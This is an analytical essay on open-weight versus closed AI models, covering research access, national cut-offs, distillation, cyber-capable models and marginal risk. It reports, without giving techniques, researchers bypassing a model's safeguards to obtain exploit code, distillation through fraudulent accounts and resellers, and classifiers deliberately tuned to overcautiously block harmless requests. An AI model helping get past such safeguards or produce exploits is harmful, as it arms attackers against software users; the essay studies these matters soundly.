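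The complaint about a company's content rules is weaker when users can go elsewhere. In 2021 no open model was close to GPT-3, so OpenAI's decision largely determined whether a character as convincing as Samantha could exist. Today, a novelist whom OpenAI turns away can use an open model that is far better than GPT-3 was. OpenAI's rule now applies only to people who choose to use OpenAI, so it needs much less justification than a rule that applies to everyone. But fraudsters can use the same open models, so the rule also prevents less fraud.

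When users can leave, a provider's content rules become weaker, which is good on balance if the people who leave mostly affect themselves. If an adult switches models to write a violent or erotic story about adults, the old provider's rule fails and nobody is obviously worse off. The effect is bad on balance for fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children, because the victims never agreed to anything and can't escape by changing models. Almost everyone supports those prohibitions, but users' ability to leave weakens them as much as it weakens fussier rules.

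Latitude, the company behind AI Dungeon, kept its ban on the exploitation of children after OpenAI could no longer insist on it. Dropping the ban would have risked its reputation, its paying customers and its place in the app stores. Someone running a modified model at home faces none of those risks. Widely shared rules therefore have a fair chance of surviving a move from one business to another, but a poor chance of surviving a move to a private machine.

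A provider can still influence who leaves. The players who sought out NovelAI in 2021 mostly objected to false alarms and to strangers reading their stories, and their subscriptions helped pay for a service that OpenAI could not supervise. Once such a service exists, people with worse intentions can use it too. A narrow rule with an accurate filter would have given lawful players less reason to build and fund an alternative, but it would not have kept the people who wanted the forbidden material. It would also do little to stop companies from adopting open models to save money, as they now do.

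## Researchers and countries that need a model nobody can withdraw

AT&T and Tinder turned to open models to save money. A scientist who has to repeat an experiment, or a government that wants its hospitals' software to keep working during a diplomatic dispute, may accept a weaker or more expensive model as long as nobody else can take it away.

### Which studies need the weights

Some research works well through an API. One recorded success is enough to show that a model can solve a certain puzzle, and other people can check a model's mathematical proof without using the model. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept closed models for both purposes but consider them, as providers now offer them, unsuitable for most research into how models behave and why.

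Researchers who use a closed model can't stop the provider from changing it. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, their scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60%. Researchers also can't separate the model from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. If a closed model beats an open one at arithmetic, the difference may come from a calculator that the provider attached.

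An API also tends to return only text, while many tests need the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. In one test, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but makes physical sense, than to "water", which does not. The model may never write either word, so its text may not show this. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that reports the probability of any word a researcher chooses. EleutherAI used such probabilities to compare GPT-NeoX-20B with GPT-3 in 2022, and nobody could run the same comparison on today's closed models.

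The table follows Michaelov and colleagues' conclusions.

| Aim of the study | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a task is possible | Enough | Enough |
| Find a solution that others can check | Enough | Enough |
| Measure how a model performs | Only if the exact version stays available | Enough |
| Compare models | Only if the researcher can also separate each model from the tools around it | Enough |
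| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the provider also reveals probabilities | Enough |
| Explain behaviour from a model's inner workings | Not possible | Sometimes enough; may also need training data or code |

Li and colleagues found differences between hosts of the same model, so Michaelov and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that companies which host open models "all resolve the versioning problem". A researcher who wants certainty has to keep a copy of the weights and record the hardware and software, because the same weights can give different results on different machines.

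The last row of the table covers interpretability research, which tries to explain how the computation inside a model produces its answers. A researcher might switch off one part of the model and see whether the answer changes. Alignment research, which aims to make models more honest, helpful and responsive to what users want, often involves training a model further and observing the result. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examines which models were used in 66 safety papers. Of the 44 papers on interpretability or alignment, 25 studied models built by the researchers or their organisations, 17 studied open models and two used a mixture. None of the 44 relied on an API alone, whereas five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety did.

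Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, so their sample leans towards industry. But it also includes 18 papers by academics. Ten of these studied open models, and only one studied a model built in-house. Without open weights, most research on the internals of language models would be left to employees of the companies that make them. EleutherAI cited safety research as one reason for publishing its models.

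In 2023, open models were often too weak to be worth studying. One of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed was interested in how models handle variables, such as when a user says that x stands for a certain word and then keeps using x. GPT-4 did this easily, but a 20-billion-weight open model struggled, so there was little point in studying the mechanism in a model that barely had the ability. Open models have since become far more capable, and the main obstacle now is cost. Few university departments own the 64 high-end chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. Shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States help by giving researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open models.

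### The withdrawal of Codex

OpenAI introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained to write code, in 2021 and offered it free as a limited beta. On 20 March 2023 it announced that it would shut Codex down three days later. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science papers with "Codex" in their abstracts. Some of these may only have mentioned the model, but the count missed papers that used it without naming it in the abstract, as well as research still under way.

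Suppose one of those papers reported that Codex solved 60 of 100 programming problems, and a second team then found that GPT-3.5, the replacement OpenAI suggested, solved 45 of them. (The numbers are invented.) The first team may have made a mistake, or GPT-3.5 may be worse at those problems. Only a test on Codex could show which. If the first team had published everything Codex wrote, others could check the scoring, but they could not try a new prompt or problem.

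*OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, an article in The Decoder, quotes OpenAI's promise about Codex after users complained: "we will continue to support it for researchers". Researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided whom to admit, and access would last for a limited, unspecified period. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired models, lists one Codex model twice, with shutdown dates of 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, so researcher access seems to have lasted about nine months longer. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models on the same day in January.

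In OpenAI's defence, nobody had paid for Codex, and an old model occupies machines that could serve a newer one. OpenAI has also lengthened its notice periods, and now promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. But the November 2026 version of OpenAI's list gives GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October to 14 January.

Longer notice of a model's withdrawal helps businesses more than it helps science, because a business needs only enough time to move its software to another model, while a scientist may want to examine a surprising result years after its publication. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its version name, but anyone who downloaded GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 can still run it.

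### An API for researchers

Bucknall and Trager propose that providers support research without publishing weights by offering a "research API". It would identify the exact model answering each request, keep old versions running, report probabilities and allow further training. It would also offer families of related models that differ in one respect, such as size, so that researchers could isolate the effect of that difference. The most trusted researchers would get deeper access under confidentiality agreements.

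Better information alone would prevent some mistakes. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publishing that the developer had not trained the model that way.

The proposal limits the spread of dangerous abilities because the provider shares only what each project needs. It is less certain that a provider could open up a model's inner workings this way. One interviewee thought researchers could map some structures inside a model without seeing the actual numbers, while another thought that even this would reveal much of the model's design.

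OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, which lets customers train its models further. Organisations that had never used the service have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Bucknall and Trager regarded basic fine-tuning as the minimum a research API should offer, and almost three quarters of the alignment papers in their sample had used some form of fine-tuning.

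A research API also lets the provider choose its own critics, because the provider decides who counts as a researcher, which projects deserve access and when to end that access, as OpenAI did with Codex. The provider can obstruct an unwelcome study without refusing it, by taking months to process the application or letting access lapse before the follow-up. Researchers who hope for renewal have a reason to soften their criticism. If confidential training data explains a model's bad behaviour, a researcher who signed an agreement to see the data may be unable to publish the explanation.

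Bucknall and Trager acknowledge that fair criteria would be hard to set. They suggest that a board separate from the company's own research could decide who gets access, or that an independent organisation could mediate between companies and researchers. A board that the company appoints and pays would only partly solve the problem. An outside body would be better if it could grant access over a company's objections, but a voluntary scheme is unlikely to give it that power.

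Research APIs would still be worth having. Anyone can study an open-weight model without permission, but some questions concern the strongest closed models, which outsiders can study only on terms their developers accept.

### Cut-offs by location, ownership and nationality

Researchers lost Codex because OpenAI retired it for everyone. Providers have also cut off particular customers while continuing to serve others.

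OpenAI never offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but developers there could often reach its API anyway. In June 2024 it warned them by email that it would block their access, and in July it did. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, no government had ordered the block.

Many developers got around OpenAI's block on China. Jiang's *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* reports that, on the first full day of the block, seven developers said they were still using OpenAI's models through third parties or virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, while planning to use Chinese models. Companies could also buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft's cloud service in China. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* reports that Microsoft published instructions for switching on the day many developers learned of the block.

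Chinese companies competed for the rest. Baidu offered customers as many free tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, according to TechNode's *Chinese AI firms try to win over OpenAI users with special offers* (2024). Alibaba's cloud business offered 22 million free tokens, and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, offered 150 million. The tokens were for the companies' own services, so developers who accepted them exchanged an American API for a Chinese one and still held no weights. These accounts don't include the number of developers who accepted. Lu thought developers put up with unstable connections to OpenAI because they still found the Chinese models worse.

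Before September 2025, Anthropic's terms barred use from certain regions, but Chinese companies kept access through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). That month Anthropic extended the ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions, wherever it operated, as RTÉ reported. Anthropic justified the change by saying that the law in such places can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can't change its owner as easily as a developer can disguise their location with a virtual private network. There is little evidence about what these companies used instead.

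Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

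The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order took Fable 5 away from its customers but left the ability that had caused the alarm available in other models. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirms that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored general access the next day.

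Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the easiest substitute was probably its own Opus 4.8. But Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the company Corridor, said businesses were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-US companies that offer open-weight models. This is one executive's impression, and businesses may never use their backups.

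### National models

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* treated the suspension as proof that the American "kill switch" over AI was real. According to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, the British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The model had been on sale for only three days, so hardly any hospitals could have depended on it yet. Politicians had more reason to worry about a later order against a model that hospitals had used for years.

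A government can train its own model from scratch, but this takes a lot of computing power. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Starting from published weights takes much less computing power. Engineers train an existing model further on local languages, laws and records, then run it on machines inside the country. The data can stay in the country, and no foreign company or government can switch the model off remotely.

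Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, has built versions of SEA-LION, its family of models for South-East Asian languages, on open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre took the more expensive approach of training a model, Apertus, from scratch, and published its weights, data and code. Swiss engineers can therefore inspect what went into Apertus, whereas AI Singapore has to trust the companies whose models it adapts for much of that information.

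Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. She is probably right for tasks like summarising medical notes or answering questions about benefits. She is less clearly right for defence against skilled hackers, because an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw before the defender does.

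Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argued that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. A customer that has lost access once will pay more for an alternative, even if it hopes never to use it.

### What a download leaves in foreign hands

A country that builds on another country's weights still depends on the original developer for the next version. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026 after years of publishing its Llama models, and Alibaba keeps its Qwen 3.6 Max closed. China's government has also drafted its own export rules. The country can keep using the model it has, but that model falls behind newer ones. A government that had settled on GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 would now be running something far worse than a free chatbot. AI Singapore gets some protection by using several developers'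 models, but it has to repeat much of the training and testing each time it changes base model.

A licence can also prevent a country from using a model. Meta's terms for Llama 4 do not allow companies based in the European Union to use its multimodal models, which handle both images and text. The files are easy to obtain, but a public hospital cannot build a service on software it has no right to use.

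The weights also reflect the developer's political choices. Chinese rules require companies that offer AI to the public to respect "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 avoids questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when it runs on a private machine. The American search company Perplexity trained R1 further to remove such restrictions and published the result as R1 1776. Because the weights are open, a government can remove another state's censorship from a model, just as a user can remove its safety training.

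This works best for restrictions that people notice. A refusal is easy to spot, but a summary of a border dispute that leaves out one side's strongest claim is much harder to catch, particularly in a language few testers speak. American models reflect their developers' judgements too, so a government would need to test any foreign model on the subjects it cares about before using the model to answer citizens' questions.

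Running an open model still requires computers, which a foreign company may control. The European Union gets about 70% of its cloud computing from outside, according to figures that Nolan attributes to EU institutions. A French ministry that runs an open model on an American company's cloud can lose access to it if the company closes the ministry's account, although the ministry can load the same weights on other machines if it has them. In June 2026, shortly before the Fable 5 suspension, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but its proposals would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control. Even the Swiss relied on an American company, Nvidia, for the hardware they used to train Apertus.

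A country that depends on a chip supplier or an open-weight developer has more time to respond to a cutoff than one that depends on an API. If the supplier stops selling or the developer stops publishing, the country can keep running the chips and weights it already has while it looks for replacements, whereas Fable 5's customers had no time to look for one.

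## How API providers respond

To keep customers who have alternatives, an API provider can ease its terms or keep its models ahead of those alternatives. Providers have done both. They have made ordinary use easier and cheaper while tightening control over their strongest models. The leverage inequality would predict roughly this pattern, since a provider can demand most from customers who have no good substitute. But providers had other reasons too, and they have rarely named open models as a cause.

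### Admission, content rules and prices

OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 on 18 November 2021, five months after EleutherAI published GPT-J. OpenAI attributed the change to its progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and monitoring for misuse, and named no competitor in its announcement. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) adds the commercial motive of growing OpenAI's business through easier sign-up, and notes that developers still needed approval for large-scale applications. The timing is the only sign that GPT-J influenced the decision, and it probably had little effect because it was much weaker than the largest GPT-3 model.

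On the same day, OpenAI prohibited adult content on the grounds that its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful uses from acceptable ones. It intended to permit more as its filters improved, so better filters alone could explain later relaxations. In 2026, when open models were better than they had ever been, OpenAI dropped a plan to allow erotic conversation, which also fits poorly with the idea that competition loosens content rules. Open models may still put pressure on those rules, but this is an inference from customers' incentives.

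The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at a 2026 conference said open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were both helping businesses control their costs. This is evidence of savings, but it doesn't establish that open models caused the closed providers' price cuts. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI or cheaper computing could also explain them.

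In 2026, Anthropic's price for a given level of ability fell, while the price of its best model on general sale rose. In April, it charged selected customers $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use at $10 and $50, a 60% reduction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this was still double the price of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic replied that a better model can cost less per finished task.

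### Closed labs that publish weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published open-weight models after testing them for misuse. At a dinner with reporters, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that without such a release "the world was gonna be mostly built on Chinese open-source models". Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, reports that he called this concern one of several factors, but said it "loomed large".

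This is the clearest documented case of open competition changing what a closed provider does. However, Altman was talking about whose models the world builds on, not about losing API customers. OpenAI released GPT-5 at about the same time and kept its weights private. A company can publish a weaker model without losing much API business if the people who choose it would otherwise have chosen a Chinese one. But the company then has no more control over that model than Moonshot has over Kimi.

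OpenAI may need to release more than one open model to keep up with competitors. Two weeks after it released its open model, DeepSeek published V3.1, which experts told Goldman matched GPT-5 on some benchmarks. William Falcon, head of the developer platform Lightning AI, expected OpenAI to respond if its open model fell meaningfully behind.

Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026 but released Muse Spark Open in October. Pressure from open rivals could explain the release, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it was the cause.

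### Making models harder to copy

A company that can't download Claude can still distil it through the API. Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. By Anthropic's count, they collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

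Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers distilling it there used resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with other customers'. Each request could look harmless, but the repetition of similar requests across many accounts revealed the campaigns. Anthropic built systems to detect such patterns, checked certain kinds of account more strictly, and shared what it learned with other laboratories and cloud companies.

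In October, Anthropic reported a much larger effect from newer methods, which reduced harvested data by around 90% to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the new safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. A model trained on these steps can learn how to reach an answer instead of having to infer the method from the answer alone. The protection probably varies by skill, since a model can learn a good deal from a finished computer program without the reasoning behind it.

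Anthropic calls this early evidence, and the company can count only the distillation it recognises. Even a 90% cut could leave many exchanges. In February Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, and a tenth of that would still be more than twice the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek.

It is also unclear how much the copied data helps. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the quantity of data a crude measure, because training on another model's outputs is hard to do well and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that it was far from the only factor in their progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting models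 because of it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its rivals, and it also argues on safety grounds that the copies lack equally strong safeguards. If its defences hold, open models should be further behind than they would otherwise be, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A provider can also decline to sell its best model to most people. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It offered the model only to organisations that build or protect important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could find and fix flaws first. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not use them safely.

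The launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*). In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need such tools. Only about 200 organisations had them, so the rest had to rely on those organisations' fixes and on weaker models.

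Security researchers disagree about how much better Mythos Preview was than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder the second time. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos was better and complains that Anthropic released too little detail for anyone to check. If he is right, refusing attackers access to Mythos does little to hinder their search for flaws.

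Turning a known flaw into a working attack is a separate skill, and the closed models' lead is easier to see here. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable models developed attacks that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The assessors switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the results measure ability, and ordinary customers would get less help from those models.

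### Fable 5 and its weaker stand-in

Anthropic put a version of this ability on general sale in June with Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen each Fable 5 conversation. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions.

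For a legitimate customer, an answer from Opus 4.8 is less of a burden than a refusal, because the customer loses only the difference between the two models. But specialists are affected more often than the average customer. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8, so a laboratory that paid for Fable 5 to help with its research in those fields would usually have got the older model. Anthropic planned to exempt approved biologists and security professionals, who would again have to apply to Anthropic for approval.

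Anthropic made the classifiers deliberately overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside researchers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud, so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. A business that has promised its clients confidentiality may find this harder to accept than the classifiers.

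After the government suspended Fable 5 in June, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This seems a poor tradeoff, because blocking a task gains time only if open models can't already do it, and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 had matched the technique's results in Anthropic's own tests. An attacker blocked by the classifier could get equivalent help from Kimi, and a programmer whose harmless request is flagged has a new reason to switch to it.

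### Restriction as delay

An API provider that withholds a model's hacking ability from the public delays access to that ability only until someone releases an open-weight model that matches it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight and closed models using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography. Their difficulty ranged from suitable for a technically minded novice to suitable for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. The second was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would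 take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model attacked the network ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. For each open-weight model, AISI then looked for the closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
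| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders who would notice an intruder, so a model that succeeds on them might not succeed against a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

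The estimate describes how long open models took to match closed ones from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warns that it does not predict how long they will take to match the large jump in April. The early evidence is mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights less than four months later, and Kimi K3 completed one of those networks, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts. But on average it got only to step 17, while the most capable American models got past step 28. Open models have therefore nearly caught up for attackers who can tolerate repeated failures, but not for those who need an attack to work reliably.

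A lag of a few months matters more when abilities grow quickly. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimates that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind the best one can complete tasks roughly 40% to 60% as long.

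What defenders gain from the delay depends on how fast they work. If they fix a share f of the remaining flaws each month, then after t months they have fixed

1 − (1 − f)^t

of the flaws they started with. At 10% a month, four months is enough to fix 34% and seven months 52%.

| Flaws fixed each month | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 13% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% | 52% |
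| 20% | 59% | 79% |

Defenders who fix 20% of flaws a month fix more in four months than those who fix 10% a month do in seven, so speeding up repairs can help more than a longer delay. The formula treats all flaws as equally dangerous and optimistically assumes that programmers add no new ones.

### How defenders have used the time

Anthropic's public counts of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects allow a rough estimate of f. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to a copy of its figures posted by Openwall (2026), a security project. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Reported flaws without a known fix rose from 1,499 to 4,458 between those dates. Maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month, or about 3.3% of the average backlog, the rate shown in the first row of the table.

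The true rate is probably higher, because some projects fix flaws without announcing it and many of the reports were recent. Companies that repair their own code can also fix flaws much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. They used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, so access to Mythos was not their main need.

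Open-source software depends heavily on volunteers, who were short of time even before Mythos existed. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, judge how serious it is, write a report, and design and test a fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, acknowledges that some maintainers asked the company to slow down. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported.

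Poor reports also waste maintainers' time. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings about five months into the project. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic listed 421 fixes on its summary page but 202 in its detailed ledger. He works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can compare the two published figures.

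A fix protects nobody until people install it. In the meantime it can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. If open models matched Mythos four months after its release, a hospital that takes three months to test updates may lose most of that time to testing. Organisations that joined Glasswing in June had already lost about two months. In the two months left, an organisation that fixed 10% of its outstanding flaws each month would have had time to fix 19% of them.

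The delay can also end early. Another company may release an equally capable model with weak safeguards, or someone may jailbreak the restricted one. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Distillation could make this happen sooner. Anthropic alleges that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which made the strongest open model in AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2, copied the hacking abilities of leading American models. If the allegation is true, defences against distillation also protect the time that Glasswing was meant to gain.

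### What attackers can use instead

An attacker who is refused access to the restricted model can run an open model or buy access to a closed one through resellers like those the distillers used.

Restricting Mythos does not prevent attacks with open models that are already public, and not every attacker needs the best model available. In AISI's tests, a full-length attack on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model performed much worse, but an attacker willing to target any poorly protected company can make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

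AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and in defences that use AI. Much of the basic work doesn't require using a restricted model to find obscure flaws. An organisation that requires two-factor authentication and installs updates promptly is better protected against today's attackers, and probably against attackers with stronger open models next year.

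When access is resold, the provider still has the weights but has lost control over who uses the model. Closing accounts has limited effect when a reseller can open new ones, but the buyer's requests still run on the provider's machines. Unlike a hacker who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine, one who buys stolen access to Fable 5 still has to get past its classifiers and leaves records that Anthropic keeps for 30 days.

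## Judging a release by what is already available

The US government's suspension of Claude Fable 5 achieved little if, as Anthropic's tests suggested, anyone could get the same ability from the open-weight Kimi K2.7. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can similarly argue that the release should do little harm if an equally capable model is already public.

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. If H(S) is the expected harm when the public has a set S of models and tools, releasing a model M adds

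H(S + M) − H(S).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that criminals using public models defraud people of $100 million a year, and that a new release would raise this to $103 million. Even if criminals used the new model for half of their fraud, its marginal risk would be only $3 million, because they would have committed most of that fraud with older models. If the same model had come out when no other was public, it might have added $60 million in fraud.

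The order of releases matters too. If two developers publish equally capable models, the first release adds nearly all the harm. A developer that expects a rival to publish in four months can argue that going first adds only four months' worth of harm. This is right if the rival does publish, but two developers may each publish only because they expect the other to.

Models with equal scores also may not be interchangeable. A release that only matches the best public model can still add risk if it is cheaper, refuses fewer requests or runs on a laptop. For an attacker, a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one, because the attacker has to get past its filters and may lose the account. A developer that defends an open release by pointing to an equally capable closed model should therefore make the comparison with the closed model's filters on.

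Existing models reduce the benefits of a release as well as its risks. A hospital or researcher that can already download an equally good model gains little from another. A low marginal risk is not enough to justify publishing weights, because the marginal benefit may be even lower.

### EleutherAI's case for GPT-NeoX-20B

In 2022 most organisations that trained large language models described them in papers but withheld the weights, usually citing the harm that public access might do. Black and colleagues disagreed with this practice and published GPT-NeoX-20B that February, giving their reasons in the paper that introduced it.

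Black and colleagues considered the risk that their model would speed up the development of more powerful AI. They thought it would contribute little, because the organisations pushing hardest already had stronger models and the most important discovery, that scaling up language models worked at all, was already widely known. Safety researchers, however, needed the weights of large models to study them, and few could afford to train their own. Black and colleagues concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, but that this depended on the circumstances of that release. They urged other developers to think carefully about what they released, how and when.

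GPT-NeoX-20B trailed the state of the art, and its scores on language tasks fell between those of OpenAI's Curie and DaVinci. But OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused DaVinci. A spammer who wanted no supervision would otherwise have had to use GPT-J or Meta's 13-billion-parameter FairSeq model. GPT-NeoX-20B was larger than both and better at many tasks, so it modestly extended what people could do without supervision.

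The release of GPT-NeoX-20B was fairly safe mainly because even the best models of the time could do little damage. That has changed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, open models trail closed ones by much more in safety than in ability. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in 2026, just as GPT-NeoX-20B trailed DaVinci, yet it could sometimes complete a simulated attack on a company network. Nearly every open model trails the state of the art, so the fact that a model does so now reveals little about whether releasing it is dangerous.

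The claim about safety researchers has held up better. For *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), Meng and colleagues changed thousands of facts stored in the weights of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they could not have done through an ordinary API. Bucknall and Trager's survey of safety papers also supports the claim. But researchers don't need every model to be open. A new release helps them most when it can do something older public models can't, and such a release is also the most likely to add risk.

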